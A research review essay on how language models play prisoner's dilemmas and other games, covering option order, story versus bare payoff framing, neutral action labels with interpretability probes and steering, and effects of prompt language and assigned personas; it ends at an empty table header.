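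Cobben and colleagues tested the effect of option order only in the Coordination game, where both players want to make the same choice and don't care which one it is. With the payoffs shown, models matched 85% of the time. When the order was shuffled, matching fell by 10.5 points on average. GPT-4o dropped to 52%, about what coin flips would give, while GPT-5.1 lost only 3 points.

This drop is weaker evidence of confusion than it looks, because picking the first item is a good way for two players who see the same list to match without talking. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reasoned this way in a story about two hospitals choosing a shared standard. It picked "Alpha" because that option came first in the text and in the alphabet, and it expected the other hospital to think alike. Shuffling the list removes the order cue. In a prisoner's dilemma, the order of the options gives a player no reason to prefer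 either one, so the switches that Robinson and Burden found are harder to defend.

The largest change came from removing the story and showing models only a payoff table with options called Action A and Action B. In the 490 dilemmas, 12 of the 14 models, all but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, then defected on both sides at least 93% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus went from cooperating on both sides in 98% of the stories to never doing so.

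Given only a table of payoffs for Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 gave way on both sides in well over 90% of games. The format and action labels were the same as in the dilemmas, so the models must have been responding to the payoffs, not defecting whenever they saw a table. They pass the responsiveness half of the test, at least on bare tables.

### Recent models and one-shot dilemmas

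Defection on bare payoffs isn't peculiar to this benchmark. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, studied rules that help models cooperate, such as enforceable contracts, and first measured how the models played without them. They used four one-shot games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a public goods game for three players
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price
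- a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust money to someone who may keep the returns

The prompts never named the games, and the actions had meaningless tags instead of labels.

The recent models, which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B, defected in all four games, most often 100% of the time. GPT-4o was again the exception. It cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money in about 80% of cases. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the six players averaged 0.07. (Gemini 3 Flash played twice, with and without written reasoning.)

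Earlier studies had attributed this kind of play to training models to reason at length before answering, but Tewolde and colleagues also found it in models that don't reason this way. Robinson and Burden saw a hint of a wider trend in the Llama and Qwen families, where models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to defect more in the stories. In GT-HarmBench, however, more capable models were not consistently more or less cooperative.

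*CoopEval* instructed every model to maximize its own points, which makes defection the correct answer in the prisoner's dilemma. The result shows that recent models can find that answer without a familiar name or label, but it doesn't show what they would do if they weren't told to maximize points. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each pairing only three times, though the models played so uniformly that a large sample wasn't needed.

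GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were tested in both *CoopEval* and GT-HarmBench. Both models can work out that defecting earns a higher payoff, yet GPT-5.2 cooperated on both sides of the GT-HarmBench dilemma in 59% of the stories, and Claude did so in 75%.

### Is it still the same game?

All of these comparisons assume that a story and its payoff table describe the same game. A story without numbers may be vague or wrong about how the players rank the outcomes. Even if it gets the ranking right, it may bring in reputations and other people that the table leaves out.

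Robinson and Burden don't describe checking whether the finished stories keep the original payoff ranking, and some of the nine they print do not. In one, the Roman emperor Theodosius II and the Persian king Bahram V each choose between armies and the economy. Both get "moderate growth" whether they both arm or both invest, so mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection and there is no dilemma. In another, Jacinda Ardern must decide whether to endorse an American presidential candidate alongside Sweden's prime minister. The story omits T, her result if she stays neutral while he endorses, so readers can't tell whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a Stag Hunt. A third story, about Apple and Google, gives the payoffs as the numbers 3, 0, 5 and 1.

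The IMF story has a similar weakness. A "short-term" gain in influence may well be worth less than moderate success shared with a partner. A model that interpreted the story that way would be right to cooperate if it expected the World Bank to cooperate too.

Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1, the same model that wrote the stories, score each one for realism and for how well it fitted the intended game. They kept only stories that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. A separate program confirmed that the payoffs of all 490 dilemmas are ranked correctly, but it did not check the text.

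Two members of the research team also read 30 stories without the payoffs and decided which game each one described. They agreed on 26, but Cobben and colleagues don't report how often their answers matched the intended game. The sample is also very small, with five stories for each game.

When Cobben and colleagues asked models to classify the games in GT-HarmBench, GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 97%, but Llama 3.2 3B only 11%. Many of the stories also state how the outcomes rank, with phrases such as "my best outcome" and "by far my worst case". Misunderstanding the ranking therefore probably doesn't explain much of the stronger models' cooperation.

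A bigger problem is that the stories include people who are affected by the game but aren't players. In one dilemma, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals, and each can explain the risks properly or rush patients into signing. The text gives the narrator's full ranking of the outcomes, which makes rushing patients the dominant choice. But the patients bear the risk, and the payoff table leaves them out. A model that refuses to rush them may understand the game perfectly and be responding to something outside it. Other payoff tables likewise leave out the citizens who live with autonomous weapons and the public that depends on an honest payment ledger.

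Concern for outsiders can also favour defection. In one of Robinson and Burden's stories, Britain and the United States decide in 1950 whether to station more troops in Europe or send economic aid to countries ruined by the war. Sending aid counts as defecting, so a model that chose it out of concern for those countries would add to the defection rate.

Reputation is another problem. Cobben and colleagues say that their one-shot design removes it, but their stories mention scandals, grateful sponsors and public trust. In principle, the narrator's ranking already accounts for these, but a reader may still give them extra weight, as GPT-4 seems to have done with friendship in Lorè and Heydari's experiment. The models are also advising the person in the story, and good advice might reasonably go beyond that person's stated preferences.

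So the fall from 98% to 0% for Claude 4.5 Opus is weak evidence that it failed to see that the story and the table were the same game. The choices in the story also affect patients, so for a model that takes harm to patients into account, the two games are different. Neither team tested obvious alternatives, such as a bare payoff table with a sentence about the harm to outsiders, or a story in which only the two players are affected. Neither team had people make the same choices, so there is no human rate to compare with.

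The experiment that added payoffs to the stories is less open to this objection. It kept the patients and citizens in the text and used the incentives the stories had already described, yet the GPT-5 models moved away from the best joint outcome by 15 points or more. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 classified more than 95% of the games correctly, so the numbers can't have done much to clarify any ranking that the words left vague.

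## Replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square"

Renaming "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square" avoids the problem with the stories, because it introduces no patients or citizens and leaves every payoff unchanged. If a model then plays differently, the change in wording caused it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) made this change in *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?* and also looked inside the models for a calculation that the wording might be overriding.

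They used four models from 2024 whose internal workings anyone can inspect: Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion and 72 billion.

### Two copies of one model, fifty rounds

The experiment uses self-play, in which two copies of the same model play each other. A match lasts 50 rounds, and before each round both copies see the payoffs and the earlier moves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mostly sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7. They also ran the games with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so a repeat produces the same 50 moves and one run per game is enough. It also means the model can't randomize its moves.

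The score is the distance from the single-round equilibrium. If the two copies cooperate in fractions a and b of the rounds, the distance is √(2a² + 2b²). It is 0 if both always defect, 1 if both choose at random with equal odds, and 2 if both always cooperate.

When the game was named and decoding was greedy, Llama 70B and both Qwen models scored 2.00, which means they cooperated in every round. Llama 8B scored 0.040, so each copy cooperated exactly once. With sampling, the three larger models again cooperated in every round in all ten of their runs, and Llama 8B averaged 0.045 over fifteen runs. The paper's first version had reported 1.24 for Llama 8B, a difference far too large to be chance.

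The larger models' cooperation may not be a mistake. The system prompt told them to maximize their own cumulative payoff "over many rounds" and didn't specify a last round. Two copies that always cooperate earn 150 points each, while two that always defect earn 50, so mutual cooperation is better for both players even though its distance from the one-round equilibrium is 2.00. But the same reasoning applies when "Cooperate" is renamed "Circle", so it doesn't justify playing differently when only the labels change.

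### The five steps

The original prompt gives a model plenty of clues. It names the Prisoner's Dilemma, calls it a classic social dilemma, and even states the solution: "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal." (An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other.) Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took the clues away in five versions:

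1. the named game, as above
2. the same game without the hint about the equilibrium
3. a neutral task description in place of the game's name
4. rescaled payoffs, so that the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0 disappear
5. neutral labels, "Circle" and "Square", for the two actions

Changing the prompt in steps shows which change affects behavior. If the title, the hint or the well-known numbers had produced the cooperation, it should have disappeared when they were removed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos place the effect at the last step and conclude that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" produce it.

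Three of the four models cooperated throughout, even though the first prompt supplied the textbook answer, which is to defect, so those three weren't simply recognizing the dilemma and reciting that answer. Recognition could still matter, because much of what people have written about the *repeated* dilemma recommends cooperating. Replacing the labels removes both a clue that this is the textbook game and a pair of words that sound kind and unkind. Because the ladder changes the labels last, it also can't show what effect changing them alone would have, with the title still in place.

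### Forty-eight games that no textbook contains

The ladder uses only one game. To see whether the result held more widely, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had a program generate 48 games with whole-number payoffs from 0 to 9. Each appeared as a "Two-Player Decision Task" with actions labelled "Circle" and "Square", and the program assigned the labels at random. Every model played each game once with greedy decoding and three times with sampling, for 50 rounds each time.

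Games like these answer a common complaint about this research. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that benchmarks built on famous games can't distinguish reasoning from recall, because the games' solutions appear so often in the training text.

The table shows the average distance from equilibrium with sampling, worked out from the published results for each game.

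| Type of game | Games | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: both have a dominant action, but both would gain by avoiding it | 6 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Other games where both have a dominant action | 6 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Only one player has a dominant action | 12 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Two equilibria without randomizing | 12 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
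| Only a randomized equilibrium | 12 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The six dilemmas matter most here. A distance gives only a range for the average cooperation rate, but the range is narrow enough to be useful. Qwen 72B cooperated in 9–12% of rounds, Qwen 32B in 19–26% and Llama 70B in 26–37%, whereas all three had cooperated in every round of the named dilemma. The payoffs also differ between these games and the named dilemma, so the comparison is less exact than the ladder, but such a large fall in all three models is hard to attribute to the payoffs.

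Llama 8B, by contrast, cooperated less when the prompt named the game, in about 2% of rounds compared with 30–42% when it didn't. The familiar wording, which states that both players defect, may have helped the smallest model reach the equilibrium.

With neutral wording, the larger models still did not reliably play the equilibrium. Llama 70B missed it fairly often even in games where the dominant action hurts nobody. Its distance from equilibrium in those games was 0.47, almost halfway to choosing at random. All four models strayed further in the dilemmas than in the other games with two dominant actions. Some of the pull toward cooperation therefore seems to come from the payoffs, which show that both players could do better, and not from the labels. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were six games of each kind.

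Results for single games could be erratic. In one neutral dilemma, Qwen 72B cooperated in 98% of rounds under greedy decoding but in less than a quarter on average across its three sampled runs. The distance score also fails to detect some one-sided play. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, greedy copies of Llama 70B and Qwen 72B switched between heads and tails in unison, so Player A won all 50 rounds. The score was still a perfect 0 because each side had played heads exactly half the time.

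### Reading a choice before the model has made it

So far the evidence is about what the models chose. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined the numbers inside Llama 8B to find out whether it had worked out the equilibrium move before choosing a different one.

A model of this kind turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers (32 in Llama 8B) adjusts one after another. After the last layer, a fixed calculation converts the final list into a probability for every fragment that could come next. The lists in between are called hidden states or activations. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "not directly human-readable", but they contain whatever the model has extracted from the prompt.

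One way to read the numbers a model computes at each layer is the logit lens. It converts the numbers from an earlier layer, such as layer 10, into word scores as if that layer were the last, which shows whether "Cooperate" or "Defect" scores higher at that point. Repeating this at every layer shows how the two words compare throughout the model.

In the paper's first version, "Defect" led from layer 0 to layer 23. "Cooperate" took the lead at layer 24 with 64.5% and rose to 84% at layer 30, but "Defect" was ahead again at the last layer with 62%. In a revised run with a fixed set of prompts, "Cooperate" peaked at 95% and ended at 39%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late surge a cooperative override, in which the model computes the equilibrium move and then something suppresses it.

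The surge was stronger in the raw version of Llama 8B, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, so that training is not the cause. In the raw model, "Cooperate" reached about 99% at layers 27 and 28 and stayed ahead to the end. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, though they present this as an interpretation, not a measured result.

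The early lead for "Defect" is the only sign in these readings that the model worked anything out, and it is weak evidence. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens favors some words over others right up to the end of the network, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats its unreliability in early layers as well established. These readings compare only two words, so a small bias toward one of them would look like a lead. The prompt also contains the sentence saying that both players defect, so the model could be copying the word from the text.

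The lens can't show what information the model uses, either. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise calls the method correlational rather than causal.

Another result fits poorly with the idea of a finished calculation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a fact from the hidden states. A probe could identify the opponent's last move with 96% accuracy at layer 0, which is unsurprising since the prompt states it. But probes for whether the model would choose the equilibrium action never exceeded 56%, where guessing gets 50%. If the middle layers had settled on defecting and the late layers had reversed it, one might expect a probe to find some trace of this.

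Similar late reversals appeared in the other named games, at layer 26 in Matching Pennies and layer 28 in the Stag Hunt. Matching Pennies has no cooperative move, so a late change in the leading word may simply be part of how this model selects its output.

### Pushing the numbers

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested whether the hidden states affect the choice by changing them and observing what was chosen. They averaged the hidden states for prompts in which both players had always cooperated, then subtracted the average for prompts in which the opponent had been defecting. The result is a direction, v, in the space of hidden states.

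Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the hidden state, so h becomes h + αv. Without steering, the model's probability of choosing "Defect" was about 61%. This rose to 99.5% at α = −5, and the probability of "Cooperate" rose to 82% at α = +10. A second method, clamping, replaces whatever amount of v the hidden state contains with a fixed amount c. The probability of cooperating was 0 at c = −30 and 93% at c = +30.

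So the model's choice changes even when the prompt stays the same. Steering also damaged the model's writing. At α = +10 the model produced fragments such as "I BUT BE HUB CO", and at the extremes it repeated a single foreign character. Clamping is better evidence because it left the text fluent.

In control tests, repeating the published recipe three times gave three directions that were almost identical to one another and almost perpendicular to the saved one. All three pushed the model to defect at α = −5, but at α = +10 two of them made it less cooperative than it was without steering. Random directions also had large effects. Clamping along two of the three at −30 raised cooperation to 79% and 86%. Only the saved direction worked as intended in every test, and the published recipe doesn't reproduce it.

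The direction comes from comparing friendly histories with hostile ones, so adding it might have the same effect as telling the model that its opponent has been cooperating. A model that reciprocates would then cooperate more, even if the direction suppressed no calculation.

A coding error invalidated one null result in the first version of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's paper. They had reported that switching off the five attention heads (small units within a layer) that most closely tracked the opponent's moves had no effect, and concluded that the override was spread across the network. In fact, the heads had never been switched off, and the paper had printed the same baseline value seven times. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos disclosed the error themselves and rebuilt the test, with a check that it could register a change.

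The choice of Llama 8B is also a problem, because the models whose behavior needs explaining are the other three, which cooperate every time in the named dilemma. Llama 8B hardly ever cooperates there, and at its last layer defection outweighs the supposed override. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did apply the lens to Llama 70B, and its final reading, corrected from 0.45 in the earlier version to 0.82, is at least consistent with how it plays.

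### Overruled calculation or familiar word

The ladder and the 48 games together give good evidence that renaming the actions changes how these models play. The readings from the layers could mean that the models had worked out the equilibrium and then overrode it, but recognition of a familiar phrase explains those readings about as well.

Results with written reasoning give the first explanation some support. In single runs from the first version, step-by-step reasoning reduced the distance in the named dilemma from 2.00 to 0.00 for Llama 70B and from 2.00 to 0.08 for Qwen 72B. Both models could evidently reach the equilibrium move when allowed to reason, but the prompt had told them what that move was. The result also depends on the model and the kind of reasoning. Qwen 32B averaged 0.44 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and Qwen 72B still averaged 1.34 when the prompt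 invited it to reason in private.

Games without loaded words give better evidence that models compute something they then fail to use. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B play games with random payoffs and actions called A and B. Their probes recovered the opponent's strategy and the game's equilibrium from the hidden states more accurately than the models could state them. The same kind of probe did little better than chance at finding the equilibrium from the raw payoffs, so the models must have done some of the computation themselves. The findings held when the team changed the action labels or turned the game into a financial decision.

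The models then made poor use of their beliefs about their opponents. In about 95% of games, a player who acted on the model's decoded belief would have earned more than the model did. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance between random play and the best possible play. The models weren't choosing between "Cooperate" and "Defect" in these games, so a habit of choosing the kinder word can't explain the shortfall. An override that favors cooperation is therefore only one of several possible reasons a model might fail to act on what it knows.

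Neutral labels may not be fully neutral inside a model. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) ran a repeated dilemma in which "green" meant cooperating and "blue" meant defecting. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into components that often match a recognizable idea, and steered the models along individual components. In Llama-3 8B, turning up a component tied to good and bad faith in negotiations cut the defection rate to 47%, and turning it down raised the rate to 75%. In Google's Gemma-2B, steering a "sacrifice" component moved the rate between 22% and 69%. The prompt had explained what each color did, and Llama-3 had evidently linked the colors to good faith.

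A component for "trust" was a plausible influence on the choice but hardly changed it, while components for the words "green" and "blue" changed it a lot. The large effect of the color words makes sense if a model's choice is partly just a choice of which word to print.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a direction for altruism in a small Qwen2.5 model. Pushing the model along it raised the average gift in a game of sharing 100 dollars from 15 dollars to 55, while pushing the other way had much weaker effects. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos interpret this asymmetry as a sign of their override, since a push toward cooperation would strengthen a mechanism that is already running, and a push away would have to work against it. But their own model shows no such resistance, as a push of −5 made it defect almost every time.

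Sun and Zhang also found that under a direction for forgiveness, the model's explanations sounded more forgiving while its moves in several games became less forgiving. This supports Lorè and Heydari's caution about the reasons models give.

It is doubtful that these results extend far beyond Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found 100% cooperation in the named dilemma, but Tewolde and colleagues found nothing comparable in newer models, though the meaningless tags in their prompts would have hidden any effect of the words. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models from seven developers and found that they play alike in competitive games and differ most over cooperation, so results on cooperation from two model families are the least likely to represent other models.

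## Changing the language of the prompt and the assigned personality

Accurately translating a prompt changes nearly all of its words, while renaming two actions changes only a few, but neither should affect the player's choices. Giving the player a personality, with a line such as "You are selfish", is different because a selfish player and a generous one can have good reasons to choose differently in the same game. Several of the main studies vary language and personality together, so their results combine a test of invariance with a change that can reasonably affect choices.

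### An interrogation in five languages

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) introduced a program of the same name that runs games between language models. The payoffs and the players' traits go in one file and the wording of the prompt in another, so the same game can run in any language.

Their main game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma set in a criminal interrogation. The outcomes are penalties, and each player tries to keep its own total low. "Option A" means defecting and "Option B" means cooperating. The game has three versions, with these penalties per round:

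| Version | Defect on a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Mild | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Harsh | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Defecting is the dominant choice in a single round of every version, but its advantage varies. Against a cooperator, it saves a player 2 points in the conventional and mild versions and 5 in the harsh one. Against a defector, it saves 4 points in the conventional version and 2 in the others.

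In February 2025, Buscemi and colleagues ran the game with Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. They translated the prompts with an automatic translator and had native speakers edit the translations. They gave each player a cooperative or a selfish personality and ran every game ten times.

It is unclear whether players knew each other's personalities. In the method as described, no player learns its opponent's personality, but the results compare games in which players knew it with games in which they didn't. The reported total of 72,000 decisions implies 18 different games per model and language. Three payoff versions and three personality pairings make nine, so only one yes-or-no condition can also have varied. That condition was probably whether players knew the number of rounds, so any conclusion about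 known personalities is shaky.

Most games ended with the models mainly defecting. Penalties were generally lowest in English, especially for GPT-4o and Claude. They stayed high in Mandarin and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral, and varied more from game to game in French and Arabic. Pairs of selfish players received consistently high penalties, and in mixed pairs the selfish player exploited the cooperative one. Pairs with at least one cooperative player cooperated more when they knew the number of rounds, although in theory a known last round should undermine cooperation.

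Buscemi and colleagues published these penalties as bar charts that pool the three payoff versions. Over ten rounds, if both players always cooperate, each receives 20 penalty points in the conventional version and 50 in the harsh one. If both always defect, each receives 60 and 80. Every language has the same mix of versions, so the comparison between languages is fair, but readers can't convert the pooled totals into cooperation rates.

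Averaged over languages and personalities, the round-by-round choices show that the models did respond to the size of the incentives. All four defected most in the harsh version and least in the mild one. Claude and Llama became more cooperative as the rounds went on. GPT-4o became more cooperative in the harsh version and more selfish in the other two. The penalties don't easily explain this, since the gain from exploiting a cooperator is largest in the harsh version.

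To compare how sensitive the models were to language, Buscemi and colleagues averaged each game's choices over the rounds, computed the variance across the five languages, and averaged that variance over the other conditions. They then divided each model's result by the largest one. Mistral was the least consistent across languages, but the least consistent model always scores 1 under this method, so the scores rank the models without showing how far apart the languages were.

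A follow-up by the same team, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), weakens the impression that English brings out the most cooperation. In it, players could exchange a message before each choice. Llama 4 Maverick had its lowest average penalties in Vietnamese. Messages reduced its penalties in Arabic and in most of the English games but raised them in Vietnamese. Messages also slightly raised GPT-4o's penalties in all three languages.

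### A shared pot in English and Vietnamese

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, extended FAIRGAME to a three-player public goods game. In each of ten rounds, a player either puts 10 units in a pot or keeps them. The program multiplies the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and splits it equally.

With a multiplier of 2.0, a player who contributes 10 units gets 6.67 back, and so loses 3.33 whatever the others do. The loss is 6.33 with the lowest multiplier and only 0.33 with the highest. Keeping the money is the dominant strategy at all three multipliers, but if all three players contribute, each gains 1, 10 or 19 units, from the lowest multiplier to the highest.

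In both languages, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o contributed more when the multiplier was higher. Between 40% and 60% of players contributed at the start. In English the contribution rate usually started higher and declined gradually, while in Vietnamese it often fell steeply in the first rounds and ended lower.

Almost all of this difference came from players with the cooperative personality. Selfish players contributed 2% of the time or less in both languages. Among cooperative players, the gap between English and Vietnamese reached 29 percentage points and was widest for GPT-4o, while Mistral contributed at nearly the same rate in both languages. *FAIRGAME* had found Mistral the least consistent model across languages, so a model's sensitivity to language in one game seems to be a poor predictor of its sensitivity in another.

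A gap between the English and Vietnamese results that appears under only one personality may come from a small difference in wording. The English prompt tells players to maximize their own payoff, which conflicts with being cooperative. The word "cooperative" and its Vietnamese equivalent may differ in how much they weaken that instruction.

The evidence is also limited. Each curve is an average of ten runs for Mistral, eight for Claude and six for GPT-4o, and Huynh and colleagues report no significance tests. They conclude that English raised cooperation substantially in all the models, which doesn't fit their results for Mistral.

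They also suggest that the prompt's language affects play through its speakers' culture. To support this, they trained a classifier to recognize standard strategies in repeated dilemmas and applied it to games in all five languages. According to the main text, models prompted in Arabic and Vietnamese most often resembled players who always defect. But according to the appendix, constant defection was most common in English and unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese, a difference they link to individualist English writing and collectivist Vietnamese norms. These results conflict, so they give the cultural explanation little support.

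### Bargaining in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

The best-documented comparison of languages, *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), paired GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku in every combination of two different models. Each ordered pair played each of three games 30 times in each of four languages, for 4,320 matches in total.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. In the buy-sell game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. In the resource exchange game, each player starts with different amounts of two resources and tries to end up with as many items as possible.

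| Measure | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi | Significantly different from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: acceptance rate | 93.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% | Gujarati, Punjabi |
| Ultimatum: opening offer | 43.3 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 38.0 | Punjabi |
| Ultimatum: proposer's payoff | 62.1 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 63.3 | None |
| Buy-sell: seller's gain | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 | None |
| Buy-sell: rounds of talk | 3.09 | 3.31 | 3.04 | 3.42 | Punjabi |
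| Exchange: items traded | 16.1 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | All three |
| Exchange: first player's payoff | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 29.5 | None |

The rejection rate in the ultimatum game more than doubled, from 6.9% in English to 15.6% in Gujarati. The average opening offer was almost the same in both languages, so stingier offers can't explain the increase. Acceptance fell by nearly 5 percentage points in Hindi, but this drop was not significant once Sinha and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Ultimatum talks also took significantly longer in all three Indian languages, by about half a round compared with 2.55 rounds in English.

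Proposers prompted in Punjabi opened 5.4 units lower than those prompted in English, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The increase in items traded in the exchange game is of similar size. The extra trading did not raise the players' combined payoff. Their average payoffs add up to 60 in every language, so each trade just moved items from one player to the other. Sinha and colleagues describe the extra trading as richer exploration, which seems too favorable.

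Language mattered much less than the choice of model in the buy-sell game. In English, GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 units as the seller, while GPT-3.5 gained less than 1. Changing the language moved the seller's average gain by about 1 unit, which was not significant.

### What a translation can change besides the words

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, reused the FAIRGAME prompts and found a mistake in the Arabic and Chinese versions, which list the four outcomes as penalties but tell the player to maximize a reward. Native speakers had edited the prompts but did not catch it. Han and colleagues kept the mistake so that their results would remain comparable, and they treat the five languages as five different prompts.

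Suppose a player follows the faulty goal and reads the conventional penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 as rewards. Option B then earns 10 against A and 2 against B, while Option A earns 6 against A and 0 against B. Option B is dominant, although both players would do better if both chose A. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the two options have swapped roles. A selfish player will choose B, which the program records as cooperation, and a cooperative player will choose A, which it records as defection.

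Huynh and colleagues apparently saw this happen without a faulty goal. When they cut the penalties to a tenth, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximize its penalties with Vietnamese prompts. They attribute this to the model misreading the size of the numbers. The mistake is easy to make, since their own paper also ranks the penalties as if they were rewards, with 10 as the temptation to defect.

A difference in a model's choices between languages may reflect how well it reads each one. Asking the model, in each language, which option carries the lower penalty would test this directly. Han and colleagues note that their checks cover the scoring of the games, not the models' comprehension.

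A translation's connotations are harder to control than its errors. The human experiments on contributions to a shared pot suggest that words for "community" differ in tone between English and German. The FAIRGAME prompts define each personality with a single adjective, so a slightly warmer or colder translation of that adjective could shift the cooperation rate even if the rules were translated perfectly.

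Sinha and colleagues reduced these problems by keeping the rules of the game in English and adding a single instruction to speak and bargain only in the target language, such as Punjabi. They reran the ultimatum game with two rewordings of that instruction and with a version written in the target language. The main patterns held. Opening offers in Punjabi averaged between 37.4 and 41.1 across the versions, while those in the other languages averaged between 41.4 and 46.4. The proposer's win rate in Punjabi was less consistent, at 70.8% with one rewording and between 52% and 57% with the other versions. A language detector found that between 90% and 98% of the turns were in the right language.

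In their comparison, the English baseline had no language instruction, whereas the other conditions told the player to bargain in a given language and to "Negotiate accordingly." That wording could lead a model to imitate a supposed Punjabi style of haggling, in which case the instruction assigns a character as well as a language. An instruction to bargain only in English would have been a better baseline. The models also differed in how fully they switched languages, since GPT-4o gave its reasons in the language of the game while the others often gave theirs in English.

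Huynh and colleagues list varying the prompt wording as future work, and *FAIRGAME* relied on native-speaking editors. In the study by Han and colleagues, the most cooperative language differed between models. This counts against the idea that each language carries a fixed norm of cooperation, because models trained on broadly similar text would then be expected to cooperate most in the same language.

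### Why a personality is more than a redescription

Translating the prompt is not supposed to change the player's goals, but assigning a persona can. A simple model represents these goals with a weight w that the player puts on its partner's money, where 0 means it values only its own money and 1 means it values both equally.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars, let w be the weight a player puts on the other player's payoff relative to their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 5 + 5w and defecting is worth 7, so cooperating is better when w is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 7w and defecting is worth 3 + 3w, so cooperating is better only when w is above 0.75.

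A player with a weight below 0.4 should therefore always defect, and one with a weight above 0.75 should always cooperate. In between, the player should do whatever it expects its partner to do. So a difference in play between a selfish and an altruistic persona isn't a failure of invariance.

A persona can still reveal a failure in two ways. The model's choices may shift in the wrong direction, as when it cooperates more after being told to be selfish. Or the model may ignore what its partner does when the persona gives it reason to care. A model assigned to value mutual benefit fails in this second way if it treats every partner alike, but a model assigned to be an altruist doesn't fail by continuing to cooperate with a defector.

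*FAIRGAME*'s results for the Battle of the Sexes are harder to judge. In this game, two players want to match but prefer different options. Matching pays 10 to the player who prefers the chosen option and 7 to the other, and a mismatch pays nothing. Models with selfish personalities matched far less often and earned little. Holding out for the 10 can be a reasonable gamble, but a selfish player who expects the other to hold out too should take the 7.

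### Altruists, athletes and traders in GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, ran an early test of this kind on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The model is now far behind current systems, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but the study's design is more careful than that of many later ones.

Phelps and Russell wrote three personas for each of four attitudes. The competitive ones included a "ruthless equities trader" and an athlete determined to win no matter what, and the altruistic ones included a philanthropist and a social worker. A control group had neutral descriptions such as "You are a helpful assistant", or none. They also randomly varied details that shouldn't matter, including the action labels, the order of the options, the use of capital letters and the partner's pronoun. This produced 450 simulated participants, so a difference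 between attitudes is unlikely to come from the wording of a single prompt.

Each participant played a six-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars. The prompt presented the game as a choice between two investment projects, and told the participant both to earn as much money as possible and to act according to its role. In a separate dictator game, the participant decided how much of a sum to give to a partner who had no say.

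| Persona | Cooperation in the dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
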